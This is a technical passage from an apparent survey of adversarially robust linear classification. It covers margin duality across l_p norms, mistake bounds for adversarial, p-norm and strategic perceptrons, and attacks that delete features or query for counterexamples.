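1. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so minᵢ⟨w,zᵢ⟩ = min over λ of ⟨w, Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ⟩. Hence γ_p is a maximum over w of a minimum over λ.
2. The expression ⟨w, Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ⟩ is linear in w and linear in λ, and both range over closed, bounded convex sets. The minimax theorem then allows the maximum and the minimum to trade places.
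3. For a fixed v, the largest value of ⟨w,v⟩ over ||w||_q ≤ 1 is ||v||_p, by Hölder's inequality and the fact that some w attains it.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) use the game in step 1 for a general norm in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) includes the Euclidean case of the formula as a lemma. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2010) prove the l_∞ case in *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability* and note that it also follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928.

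Half of the result can be proved without a minimax theorem. For any w with ||w||_q ≤ 1 and any v in the hull, the smallest score is at most ⟨w,v⟩, which is at most ||v||_p. So any point v in the hull gives an upper bound, ||v||_p, on the margin of every linear classifier.

The two training points that misled the perceptron in the first section give z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0.01, 1), whose convex hull is the segment between them. In l_∞ distance, the segment's closest point to the origin is about (0.503, 0.503), so γ_∞ ≈ 0.503. In Euclidean distance, γ_2 ≈ 0.711. In l_1 distance, the closest point is z₁ itself, so γ_1 = 1. The weight vector (1, 1) has margins of 0.5, 0.707 and 1 in the same order, so it is very close to the best for all three norms.

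The closest point v* also yields an attack that destroys separability. The attacker moves each xᵢ by −yᵢv*, which has l_p norm γ_p and is the same vector for every example, up to a sign set by the label. Every zᵢ then shifts by −v*, so the weighted average that equaled v* becomes 0. For any w, the same weighted average of its inner products with the shifted points is also 0, so those products cannot all be positive.

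For classifiers with an offset b, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) shows that the largest attainable margin is half the Euclidean distance between the convex hulls of the two classes. The same holds for every l_p norm, because optimizing over b forces the weights λ to split evenly between the classes, so v is half the difference between a point of one hull and a point of the other. The attacker can move both classes, so each has to move only half the distance between the hulls for them to meet.

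### Inequalities between the margins

Every vector satisfies ||v||_∞ ≤ ||v||₂ ≤ ||v||₁. Taking the minimum over the hull preserves the order, so

γ_∞ ≤ γ_2 ≤ γ_1.

The dimension d also limits how far apart these margins can be. A vector with d coordinates has ||v||₂ ≤ √d·||v||_∞. If v is the hull point closest to the origin in l_∞ distance, then γ_2 ≤ ||v||₂ ≤ √d·γ_∞, so γ_∞ ≥ γ_2/√d. The same argument gives γ_2 ≥ γ_1/√d.

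The margins γ_∞ and γ_2 are equal exactly when v₂, the hull point closest to the origin in Euclidean distance, lies on a coordinate axis, and in that case all three margins are equal. If v₂ lies on an axis at distance c from the origin, the best Euclidean classifier uses only that feature and gives every example a score of at least c. Its weight vector has a single nonzero entry of size 1, so its norm is 1 for every q and all three margins are at least c. They are also at most c, because ||v₂||_p = c for every p. If v₂ has two or more nonzero coordinates, then γ_∞ ≤ ||v₂||_∞ < ||v₂||₂ = γ_2.

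At the other extreme, γ_∞ = γ_2/√d exactly when all the coordinates of v₂ have the same absolute value, and γ_1 is then √d·γ_2. The individual examples can look different from v₂. For instance, a data set may have a hundred features that vary across examples and still have v₂ on an axis, if the variation in the other ninety-nine averages to zero.

### Many weak features against one strong feature

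The simplest data sets consist of a symmetric pair: the point μ with label +1 and the point −μ with label −1. Both give z = μ, so the hull is a single point and γ_p = ||μ||_p. In 100 dimensions, two choices of μ realize the two extremes:

| μ | γ_∞ | γ_2 | γ_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| every entry 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| one entry 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A rotation turns one data set into the other, so the two are the same in Euclidean terms, but rotations do not preserve the other norms. An l_∞ attacker can move all hundred weak features by 0.1 at once, so together they provide no more protection than one. The l_1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, so an l_1 attacker needs a budget of 10 to cancel all hundred. With d such features, γ_∞ stays at 0.1, while γ_2 grows as 0.1√d and γ_1 as 0.1d.

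The dual formula extends this to larger data sets. Giving all n examples equal weight shows that

γ_∞ ≤ maxⱼ |(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢⱼ|,

so the l_∞ margin can't exceed the average signal in the strongest single feature. The same holds for any other weighting of the examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Singer connect this to boosting, a method that builds an accurate classifier out of many crude rules. If each feature is the output of one crude rule, γ_∞ is the largest number such that, under every weighting of the examples, some rule or its negation has at least this much average agreement with the labels. Their paper calls it the l_1 margin, after the norm on the weights.

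*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a set of images with many weak features. Images in one class contain a vertical line and have a small constant *a* added to every pixel. Images in the other class contain a horizontal line and have *a* subtracted from every pixel. The classes are not linearly separable by line direction alone, so a linear classifier has to rely on brightness. The best one weights all pixels equally and has a Euclidean margin of √d·*a*. The class averages differ by 2*a* in every pixel, so by the hull argument the margin is at most *a* under l_∞ and d·*a* under l_1, and the same classifier attains both limits.

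When a is small, a barely visible change in brightness flips the prediction while the line stays where it was. Fawzi and colleagues also give a quadratic classifier for four-pixel images that does detect the line's direction. Fooling it takes an average Euclidean change of about 0.71, regardless of a. The attainable margin therefore limits only linear classifiers, so a small γ_p does not show that every classifier for the task is easy to fool.

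A learner might rely on weak features because averaging many of them cancels noise. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) give an example in which the target y is a number with standard deviation 1. Each of m features equals y/√m plus independent noise with standard deviation 1/√m. A predictor with all weights equal to 1/√m has a mean squared error of 1/m, which approaches 0 as m grows. Its weight vector has l_2 norm 1 but l_1 norm √m, so an l_∞ attacker can shift the prediction by ε√m. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the mean squared error without an attack is 0.01, but the attacker can shift the prediction by 1, which is one standard deviation of the target. An l_2 attacker with the same ε can shift it by only 0.1.

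Ribeiro and Schön conclude that the error under l_∞ attack can grow without limit while the ordinary error goes to zero. This result depends on keeping the attack budget ε fixed. Each feature shrinks as the number of features m grows, so a fixed ε eventually becomes much larger than any feature. If ε shrinks in proportion to the features, the largest shift an attack can cause stays constant. They note that other ways of scaling the inputs can give quite different results.

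### Which weights attain the margin

The best w has to attain equality in Hölder's inequality with the closest hull point v*, which determines much of its shape:

- p = ∞: w has nonzero entries only where v* is largest in absolute value.
- p = 2: w points along v*.
- p = 1: w has entries of ±1 wherever v* is nonzero.

For p = ∞ and p = 1, the problem is a linear program, and some solution lies at a corner of the feasible region. With n training examples, a corner solution for l_∞ attacks has at most n nonzero weights, however many features there are. For l_1 attacks, all but at most n − 1 of the weights have the maximum absolute value. Sparse weights help against l_∞ attacks because the attacker can change every feature at once, and each additional nonzero weight lets it shift the classifier's output further. An l_1 attacker does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest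 absolute weight, so the best defence is to keep the weights similar in magnitude.

For the symmetric pair with entries of 0.1, any nonnegative weights that sum to 1 attain γ_∞, whether sparse or spread out. Adding one strong feature breaks this tie, as in the pair ±μ in 101 dimensions where the first entry of μ is 1 and the other hundred are 0.2. The table gives the margins of the best classifier for each norm on this pair.

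| Classifier | l_∞ margin | l_2 margin | l_1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| best for l_∞: first feature only | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| best for l_2: w = μ | 0.24 | **2.24** | 5 |
| best for l_1: all weights equal | 0.21 | 2.09 | **21** |

All three classifiers label the clean data correctly. An l_∞ attack with ε = 0.5 defeats the two that use the weak features, and an l_1 attack with ε = 2 defeats only the one that does not use them. The classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, which a standard support vector machine would choose, attains only a quarter of the largest possible l_∞ margin. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with a separator that has the largest Euclidean margin on the training points but makes many errors on test points under l_∞ attack. Adversarial training by gradient descent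 does not necessarily attain γ_p either, because it maximizes the mixed-norm margin.

Experiments agree with the predicted shapes. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) trained support vector machines with different penalties on the weights w. They used two datasets, one of spam represented by 200 words and one of PDF files represented by 114 keyword counts. They then attacked the classifiers by changing as few features as possible. The classifier that penalized ||w||_∞, the norm dual to l_1, lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew.

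Demontis and colleagues measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weights by E = ||w||₁/(d·||w||_∞), which ranges from 1/d for a single nonzero weight to 1 for equal absolute weights. By the distance formula, d·E is the ratio of a point's l_1 distance from the boundary to its l_∞ distance. But E did not predict how the classifiers ranked in robustness on the PDF files, where a machine with a mixed penalty, (1 − ρ)||w||₁ + ρ||w||_∞, had less even weights than the standard one and still resisted attack better. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the attacker being able to add keywords but not remove them, whereas E does not distinguish between adding and removing.

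*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports the opposite for l_∞ attacks. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, linear classifiers with more zero weights were more robust to l_∞ attacks of size 0.1, while their robustness to Euclidean attacks stayed about the same or fell slightly. The gains lasted until so few nonzero weights remained that accuracy on clean images dropped.

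A larger margin on the training points doesn't guarantee a lower robust risk on new ones. Tsilivis and colleagues compared upper bounds on the robust risk under l_∞ attacks for learners that limit either ||w||₁ or ||w||₂. Limiting ||w||₁ gives the better bound under attack when the true weights are sparse. When the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, limiting ||w||₂ gives the better bound, even though ||w||₁ is the dual of the attack norm. In that case the attack adds about the same amount to both bounds, but the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the attack is larger when ||w||₁ is limited. A lower upper bound doesn't prove that the risk itself is lower, but their simulations on synthetic data supported the predictions.

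### Why equal budgets are not comparable

Since γ_∞ ≤ γ_2 ≤ γ_1 for every data set, we learn nothing about a particular data set by finding that its margin is smallest under l_∞ attacks. For equal ε, the l_∞ attacker can make every change that the l_1 and l_2 attackers can, and many more. To compare the attacks fairly, we have to adjust their budgets first, and there are two common ways to do it.

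The first is to keep the typical change per coordinate fixed. A change of size c in every coordinate has l_p norm c·d^(1/p), so Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, set

ε_p = ε_∞·d^(1/p).

Setting the attack budget in proportion to d^(1/p), where d is the input dimension, preserves the average ratio of the image's Euclidean length to that of the change, so the budget might correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. Under this scaling, the number to compare across norms is γ_p/d^(1/p).

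The second way is to divide the margin by the l_p radius of the data, R_p = maxᵢ||xᵢ||_p. The result always lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the units of the features. Diakonikolas and colleagues do this implicitly by assuming that all inputs lie in the unit l_p ball. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) uses a similar standard, but with the average norm of the data points instead of the largest, and counts an attack as small only if its budget is far below that average.

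The table compares the two methods on four data sets in 100 dimensions. The first two are the symmetric pairs from before. In the third, the first feature equals the label and the other 99 are irrelevant. Each of the 99 is +1 or −1, and every pattern of them appears with its negation in the same class. The fourth disturbs two features of the pair with entries of 0.1 by adding (1, −1, 0, …, 0) to each point or subtracting it. Each cell lists the values for l_∞, l_2 and l_1 in that order.

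| Data | γ_p | γ_p/d^(1/p) | γ_p/R_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weak features | 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| one strong feature | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 1, 1, 1 |
| one strong, 99 irrelevant | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 1, 0.1, 0.01 |
| 100 weak, two disturbed | 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.09, 0.58, 0.85 |

Rescaling the budget reverses the order of the norms, so l_∞ now has the largest margin or ties for it. For every data set, γ_1/d ≤ γ_2/√d ≤ γ_∞, because ||v||_p/d^(1/p) never decreases as p grows. The rescaled l_1 budget is large enough to change every feature by ε_∞, and the attacker may use all of it on one feature. With ε_∞ = 0.1 and 100 features, that feature can move by 10, which is impossible for a pixel with values between 0 and 1.

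Simon-Gabriel and colleagues find that if the entries of the loss gradient are of similar size, the attack norm makes no difference once the attack budget is rescaled to ε_p = ε_∞·d^(1/p). For a linear classifier, this condition means that the weights have similar absolute sizes. The l_p attacker can then lower the score by ε_p||w||_q, which is proportional to ε_∞·d^(1/p)·d^(1/q) = ε_∞·d for every p. With sparse weights, the drop in score depends on p, as the second row shows.

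Dividing by the radius lets the ranking depend on the data. It favours l_∞ in the third row and l_1 in the fourth, and shows no difference in the first two. However, it also depends on properties of the data that don't affect whether an attack succeeds. The second and third data sets have the same attainable margins and the same best l_∞ classifier, which ignores the other 99 features. Their scores differ by a factor of up to 100 only because of these irrelevant features.

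The ratio is more useful for analyzing learning than for comparing attackers. The perceptron's mistake bound, (R/γ)², depends on the data only through the Euclidean version of this ratio. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) uses a similar ratio, the diameter of the data divided by the margin. It measures both in Euclidean distance even when the attack uses another norm, because this ratio determines how many samples a maximum-margin learner needs when there is no attacker.

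## Mistake bounds for the adversarial perceptron

The perceptron's mistake bound guarantees that w classifies every training point correctly after at most (R/γ)² updates, but the margin may be arbitrarily small. To withstand an evasion attack with budget ε, w must classify every point with a margin above ε, so the adversarial perceptron keeps updating until it does. Novikoff's argument still bounds the number of updates, but the bound now depends on how far ε is below the attainable margin.

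### The Euclidean case

For a Euclidean attack, the algorithm that Charles and colleagues call the α-Perceptron runs as follows:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. Take the next example (x, y). If y⟨w,x⟩ > ε||w||₂, leave w alone.
3. Otherwise replace w by w + yx − εw/||w||₂, and go on to the next example. (While w = 0, the last term is 0.)

Suppose every input has length at most 1, and some unit vector u separates the data with margin γ > ε. Then the algorithm makes at most

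((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

updates. The proof follows the same two quantities as before. Each update adds y⟨u,x⟩ − ε⟨u,w⟩/||w||₂ to ⟨w,u⟩. The first term is at least γ, and ⟨u,w⟩/||w||₂ is at most 1, so ⟨w,u⟩ grows by at least γ − ε. The squared length of w changes by

2(y⟨w,x⟩ − ε||w||₂) + ||yx − εw/||w||₂||₂².

The first part is never positive, because step 3 only runs when y⟨w,x⟩ ≤ ε||w||₂. The second part is at most (1 + ε)². After M updates,

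M(γ − ε) ≤ ⟨w,u⟩ ≤ ||w||₂ ≤ (1 + ε)√M,

which gives the bound. Once the updates stop, every example passes the test in step 2, so w has a margin above ε.

The budget appears twice in the bound. The attack makes the examples up to ε longer, which hardly matters, and it uses up ε of the margin, which matters a great deal when ε is close to γ. For γ = 0.5:

| Budget ε | Share of the margin | Bound of Charles and colleagues | Refined bound |
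|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 196 | 85 |
| 0.45 | 90% | 841 | 320 |

The last column comes from a refinement derived here. The factor (1 + ε)² allows for an attacked example of length 1 + ε, which occurs only when yx points directly away from w. But such an example also makes the first part of the change strongly negative, and the proof throws that away. Step 3 amounts to shortening w by ε and then adding yx. If ||w||₂ ≥ ε, the new squared length is therefore at most

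(||w||₂ − ε)² + 2ε(||w||₂ − ε) + 1 = ||w||₂² + 1 − ε².

If w is shorter than ε, the next vector has length at most 1 + ε. Combining the two cases gives M ≤ (1 − ε²)/(γ − ε)² + 2ε/(1 − ε). The bound on updates still grows as 1/(γ − ε)², with a smaller constant.

*Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (2025) notes that the classical bound is tight for the ordinary perceptron. One example is the data set of four unit vectors along the axes of four-dimensional space, all labelled +1. The attainable margin is 0.5, and the perceptron makes exactly 4 updates because each new vector is perpendicular to w when it first arrives. If the examples repeat in a fixed order, the adversarial perceptron also needs only 4 updates at ε = 0.25 and about 30 at ε = 0.4, so even the refined bound is loose on this data set.

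On the two training points from the first section, the ordinary perceptron stopped after one update with a margin of 0.01. With ε = 0.5, the adversarial perceptron makes four updates, alternating between the two points, and stops at about (0.83, 1.36), with a margin of 0.52. The largest possible margin is 0.71.

The theorem bounds the number of updates, but most of the running time may be taken up by checking examples that already pass the test. Charles and colleagues draw examples at random. While at least one of the n examples fails, each draw has at least a 1/n chance of picking a failing one, so the expected number of draws before the algorithm finishes is at most n times the bound on updates.

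### Budgets above the attainable margin

If ε > γ, the algorithm never stops, because stopping requires a w with a margin above ε and no w has a margin above γ. The perceptron's robust loss on an example (x, y) is max(0, −y⟨w,x⟩ + ε||w||₂). For any nonzero w, some example has y⟨w,x⟩ ≤ γ||w||₂ < ε||w||₂, so its loss is positive. Every loss is zero at w = 0, so the only minimizer of the robust loss is a vector that is useless as a classifier.

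Suppose the data set contains only the example x = (0.5, 0) with label +1, so γ = 0.5, and let ε = 0.6. The first coordinate of w runs through 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and then starts again at 0.5. Every nonzero vector in this cycle has the largest possible margin, 0.5, but the test in step 2 requires a margin above 0.6. If ε = γ, the classifier with the largest margin still has zero robust loss, but the algorithm never stops because the test requires a margin strictly above ε.

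This is awkward in practice because the learner usually doesn't know γ, but a long run does give an upper bound on it. Rearranging the mistake bound shows that if the algorithm has made M updates, then γ ≤ ε + (1 + ε)/√M. With ε = 0.4 and 19,600 updates, for example, the attainable margin is at most 0.41.

### Other attack norms

For an attack in another norm, the algorithm subtracts a different vector. Let s be the subgradient of ||w||_q for which −yεs is the best attack given earlier, with s = 0 while w = 0. Whenever y⟨w,x⟩ ≤ ε||w||_q, the algorithm replaces w by w + yx − εs.

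The following bound is derived here and is not a published theorem. A close forerunner is the fixed-margin perceptron in *Incremental p-margin algorithm for classification with arbitrary norm*, which aims for a chosen margin in any norm. That paper also runs its perceptron several times to approach the largest margin, which is one way to deal with not knowing γ_p.

Let w* attain γ_p with ||w*||_q = 1, let R₂ be the largest Euclidean length of an input, and let ε < γ_p.

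1. Each update adds y⟨w*,x⟩ − ε⟨w*,s⟩ to ⟨w,w*⟩. Since ||s||_p ≤ 1, Hölder's inequality gives ⟨w*,s⟩ ≤ 1, so the increase is at least γ_p − ε.
2. Since ⟨w,s⟩ = ||w||_q, the squared Euclidean length of w changes by 2(y⟨w,x⟩ − ε||w||_q) + ||yx − εs||₂². The first part is again at most zero.
3. For p ≥ 2, a vector with l_p norm 1 has Euclidean length at most d^(1/2−1/p). The second part is therefore at most (R₂ + εd^(1/2−1/p))².
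4. After M updates, M(γ_p − ε) ≤ ⟨w,w*⟩ ≤ ||w*||₂||w||₂ ≤ ||w*||₂(R₂ + εd^(1/2−1/p))√M.

Hence

M ≤ ||w*||₂²(R₂ + εd^(1/2−1/p))²/(γ_p − ε)².

For p = 2 this is the theorem of Charles and colleagues again, because ||w*||₂ = 1 and the power of d is 1.

The bound depends on the dimension d directly through the term εd^(1/2−1/p), which is ε√d for an l_∞ attack. It can also depend on d through R₂, since an input whose entries all have size 1 has Euclidean length √d. The factor ||w*||₂ can cancel both effects. It equals 1 if the best classifier uses a single feature, but falls to d^(−(1/2−1/p)) if all the weights have the same size. If several classifiers attain γ_p, the bound holds for each of them, so the one with the smallest Euclidean length gives the tightest bound.

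For p < 2, step 3 is easier because s has Euclidean length at most 1. The explicit power of d then disappears, but ||w*||₂ can be as large as d^(1/p−1/2).

### The p-norm perceptrons

The factor of √d arises because the proof measures w in Euclidean length while the attacker uses another norm. A different family of algorithms avoids this mismatch. In *General Convergence Results for Linear Discriminant Updates*, Grove, Littlestone and Schuurmans (2001) noticed that several old algorithms store the sum z of the vectors yx on which they made mistakes, up to a constant factor, and differ only in the function f they use to compute each weight w_j = f(z_j). Choosing f(z) = z gives the perceptron, and f(z) = e^z − e^(−z) gives a version of Winnow, Littlestone's algorithm that multiplies its weights instead of adding to them.

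Grove and colleagues placed the p-norm perceptrons between these two. These perceptrons use f(z) = sign(z)|z|^(r−1), where the parameter is called r because it need not equal the attacker's p. Setting r = 2 gives the ordinary perceptron. With r = 10, an entry of z twice as large as another gets 512 times the weight, so the classifier relies mostly on the features whose entries are largest in absolute value.

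The mistake bound has almost the same proof as the perceptron's. Scale w so that it is the gradient of ½||z||_r², which changes no prediction. For r ≥ 2,

||z + yx||_r² ≤ ||z||_r² + 2y⟨w,x⟩ + (r − 1)||x||_r².

On each mistake the middle term is at most zero, so ||z||_r² grows by at most (r − 1)R_r², where R_r is the largest l_r norm of an input. ⟨z,u⟩ grows by at least γ_r, where u is the classifier that attains the l_r margin. By Hölder's inequality, the algorithm therefore makes at most (r − 1)(R_r/γ_r)² mistakes. Grove and colleagues stress that such bounds depend on a product of dual norms, one for the inputs and one for the target weights, so the algorithm with an intermediate r can outperform both the perceptron and Winnow on suitable data.

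These bounds concern plain mistakes. Gentile's *A New Approximate Maximal Margin Classification Algorithm* (2001) gives an algorithm of this family, ALMA_p, that also reaches a large margin. For any p ≥ 2, it needs on the order of (p − 1)/(ν²γ_p²) updates to obtain an l_p margin above (1 − ν)γ_p, where ν is the fraction of the margin the algorithm is allowed to lose and γ_p is measured after scaling the inputs to l_p norm at most 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues state the same bound for finite p and one of order log d/(ν²γ_∞²) for p = ∞, crediting both to Gentile. They use these results in learning from noisy labels.

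The attacked update leads to bounds of the same order, by another derivation made here. Store z + yx − εs instead of z + yx, and update whenever y⟨w,x⟩ ≤ ε||w||_q. With r = p, the argument above gives

M ≤ (p − 1)(R_p + ε)²/(γ_p − ε)².

For an l_∞ attack, r cannot be infinite, but r = 2 ln d is large enough once d is at least 3. No vector's l_r norm then exceeds √e times its l_∞ norm, and the bound becomes

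M ≤ e(2 ln d − 1)(R_∞ + ε)²/(γ_∞ − ε)².

The attack in this algorithm is still the exact l_∞ attack. Only the way the algorithm turns its record into weights has changed.

Two data sets from the previous section show when this helps. In the first, one feature equals the label and all the others are irrelevant values of ±1. The second is a symmetric pair in which every feature is weak, with size 0.1. The budget is half of γ_∞ in both cases.

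| Data | Dimension | Euclidean bound | Bound with r = 2 ln d |
|---|---|---|---|
| one strong feature, the rest irrelevant | 100 | 900 | 200 |
| one strong feature, the rest irrelevant | 10,000 | 90,000 | 426 |
| all features weak | 100 | 9 | 200 |
| all features weak | 10,000 | 9 | 426 |

When many features are irrelevant, the Euclidean bound grows in proportion to d, while the other bound grows only with log d. The Euclidean bound doesn't grow with d if the features are many and weak but all help, because the equal weights in w* cancel the factor of d.

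A lower bound shows that the perceptron can make many more mistakes than Winnow on sparse problems. Comparing upper bounds alone could not prove this. *The Perceptron Algorithm versus Winnow* (Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, 1997) studies rules that label an example positive when at least one of k chosen yes-or-no features, out of N, is present. An adversary who picks the examples can force the perceptron to make on the order of kN mistakes, while Winnow makes at most on the order of k log N. The linear dependence on the dimension is therefore a weakness of the perceptron's additive updates on sparse problems, even without an attacker at test time.

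A learner with access to the whole data set can improve on all of these in its dependence on the margin. *On Accelerated Perceptrons and Beyond* (2022) gives an algorithm for the p-norm problem that separates n examples in O(√((p − 1) log n)/γ) steps, instead of (p − 1)/γ². But each step reweights all n examples, whereas a perceptron step uses only one, and the result guarantees only that the data end up on the correct side of the boundary.

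### Deleted and corrupted features

So far the learner has received clean examples and attacked them itself. When someone else controls the examples it sees, the guarantees differ and the perceptron's update needs different changes.

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, consider an attacker who deletes features by setting them to zero. Each feature has a value that reflects its importance, and the attacker may delete any set whose total value is at most N. In each round of their online protocol, the attacker deletes features from the next input, and the learner predicts from the remaining features and then sees the correct label.

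An ordinary perceptron has no limit on its individual weights. If one feature is very informative, the weight vector can depend on it almost entirely, and an attacker then needs to delete only that feature. Dekel and colleagues showed this with a support vector machine, which has the same weakness. They took 20 features from a linearly separable problem, flipped each label with probability 0.2, and added two exact copies of the label as extra features. The support vector machine made no errors with one copy deleted, but with both deleted its error rate was 47.7%. A linear program that limits the size of each weight had an error rate of 22% with both deleted, close to the best possible on the remaining features.

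Their perceptron enforces the same limit. After a round with positive loss, it adds a small multiple of yx on the visible features, and then clips every weight to the range from −C to C. The loss is a hinge loss under the worst permitted deletion, and it demands a higher score when more of the features survive. For inputs with l_1 norm at most 1, the average loss over n rounds is at most

(average loss of the best fixed classifier with weights in that range) + C√(2(d + 1)/n).

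Unlike the bounds above, this bound does not require separable data. With d = 100 features and C = 2, its second term falls below 0.1 after about 81,000 rounds. The bound depends on d because a vector of d weights, each of size C, has squared length dC².

They get a classifier for later use by running the algorithm on a training set with simulated deletions and averaging the weight vectors from all rounds. The bound then extends to new inputs under attack, with an extra term for the randomness of the sample. In their experiments, this method was faster than the linear program but seemed slightly less accurate.

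The limit on the weights also helps when the attacker replaces N features of their choice with random noise, as in a contaminated blood sample. If the noise lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero, it lowers the score by more than C√(2N ln(1/η)) with probability at most η. A large enough margin on the intact features therefore protects against both kinds of damage.

### Applicants who change their own features

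In strategic classification, the inputs come from people who want a positive prediction, such as loan applicants. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) studies a protocol in which the learner first announces its current classifier. An applicant with true features x can then move them by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, but does so only if that changes the prediction from negative to positive, and moves them no further than necessary. The learner sees only the features after any move, makes its prediction, and then learns the true label.

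The ordinary perceptron can fail here on three points. Let ε = 0.5, and let A = (−1, 0) be negative, B = (0, −1) positive and C = (−0.5, −1) negative. A arrives first, giving w = (1, 0), which correctly classifies B as positive. But C moves to B's position, (0, −1), and is also classified as positive. The perceptron subtracts the observed point, giving w = (1, 1). B is now 0.71 from the boundary, too far to reach it, so it is wrongly classified as negative. Adding B returns w to (1, 0), and the cycle never ends if B and C keep arriving in turn. The vector (1, 0.5) would classify all three points correctly after their moves.

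Ahmadi and colleagues make two changes. First, they raise the threshold, so an applicant needs ⟨w,x⟩/||w||₂ ≥ ε for a positive prediction. Anyone who moves then lands exactly on the threshold, so the learner knows who might have moved, but not how far. Second, if a negative example sits exactly on the threshold, the learner moves it back by the full distance ε, to x − εw/||w||₂, before using it in the update.

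Moving it back too far does no harm. The proof shows that w always keeps a nonnegative inner product with the ideal classifier, so moving a negative example against w can only place it further on its correct side. Positive examples need no substitute, since their own moves have the same helpful effect. The algorithm therefore makes at most

((R + ε)/γ)²

mistakes, where γ is the Euclidean margin of the true features and ε is at most R.

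The denominator uses γ instead of γ − ε. With R = 1, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.45, the bound is 8, compared with 841 for the adversarial perceptron, and it stays finite even if ε exceeds γ. The bounds differ only because the two kinds of opponent have different goals. A hostile attacker pushes every example towards the wrong side, whereas applicants all move towards the positive side, which helps the learner when they are truly qualified. The bound gives no guarantee against somebody who wants to get a qualified applicant rejected.

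The usual way to handle an offset, adding a coordinate that always equals 1, also fails. Ahmadi and colleagues give a second three-point example in which the algorithm then cycles forever, so they handle offsets differently. If the cost of moving is a weighted sum of the absolute changes, the mistake bound becomes (1 + (d + 1)(R + ε)²)/γ², where ε is now the furthest anyone can move along a single feature. This version of the algorithm assumes that a larger value of each feature is always better. It resets negative weights to zero after every update, and the d resets introduce the dimension into the bound. They left open whether a bound like the ordinary perceptron's is possible for data that no linear classifier separates.

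Making few mistakes does not guarantee a large margin. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024) extend the algorithm to other norms in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, using a subgradient of the dual norm as the direction of movement. They also show that the Strategic Perceptron can keep giving applicants a reason to alter their features forever, and so may never reach the classifier with the largest margin. One of their algorithms solves a maximum-margin problem on the reconstructed points at every step. Under assumptions about how the data are generated, it almost surely converges to the best classifier for the true features.

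*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) presents a later variant that uses no substitute points. It keeps the higher threshold but updates only on examples that cannot have been altered, given their position.

### Learners who can ask for counterexamples

Under the error-region definition of robustness, random labelled examples are not enough, as the earlier example with two identical bits showed. Gourdeau therefore lets the learner ask local equivalence queries. The learner picks a training example x and asks whether its current classifier agrees with the true rule everywhere within distance λ of x. The answer is either yes or a point in that ball where the two differ.

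If the query radius λ is smaller than the attacker's budget ε, no number of queries is enough to learn linear classifiers on binary features for every distribution. Suppose all features are off in every example. Consider two possible target rules, one that is positive when the first ε features are all on and another that is positive when the first ε + 1 are. Both rules are negative everywhere the learner can query, but they differ at the point where only the first ε features are on, which the attacker can reach. The learner therefore has to guess between them, and its expected robust risk is at least 1/2.

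If λ = ε, an online learner that makes at most M mistakes solves the problem. Each counterexample counts as a mistake, so the learner receives at most M of them. But an update may cause an example that passed earlier to fail, so the learner has to check all n examples again after each update, which gives Gourdeau's bound of n·M queries. For linear classifiers on d binary features, with integer weights whose absolute values sum to at most W, including the offset, Winnow has M of order W² log d.

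With real-valued features, the perceptron has no finite mistake bound in this protocol. Its usual bound requires a positive margin, which is not guaranteed here because the true boundary may pass through a perturbation ball, and counterexamples can then come arbitrarily close to it. Other learners have the same problem, since even for a single threshold on a line, an opponent can keep halving the interval of remaining candidates forever.

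Gourdeau's remedy is to limit the attacker's precision. A counterexample z counts only if the classifier and the true rule each give a constant answer within distance τ of z, and the two answers differ. Every valid counterexample then lies at least τ from the true boundary, and the ordinary perceptron makes at most (B/τ)² mistakes, where B bounds the length of any input the attacker can produce. With B = 1 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 10,000 mistakes, with up to 10,000 queries for each training example. For thresholds on a line, the best algorithm needs only about log(B/τ).

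The budget ε does not reduce the margin in this bound. A larger budget lets an attacker reach more points, but a counterexample is accepted only if it lies clearly on one side of the true boundary, and the learner then sees its true label.

### Attacked inputs before clean ones

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) also drops the assumption that the data are a random sample. In each round, the opponent first shows the learner an attacked input z. The learner predicts a label, and the opponent then reveals the true label and a clean input x whose perturbation ball contains z. The opponent can choose x after seeing the prediction, as long as some classifier in the class is still correct on the whole ball around every clean input so far.

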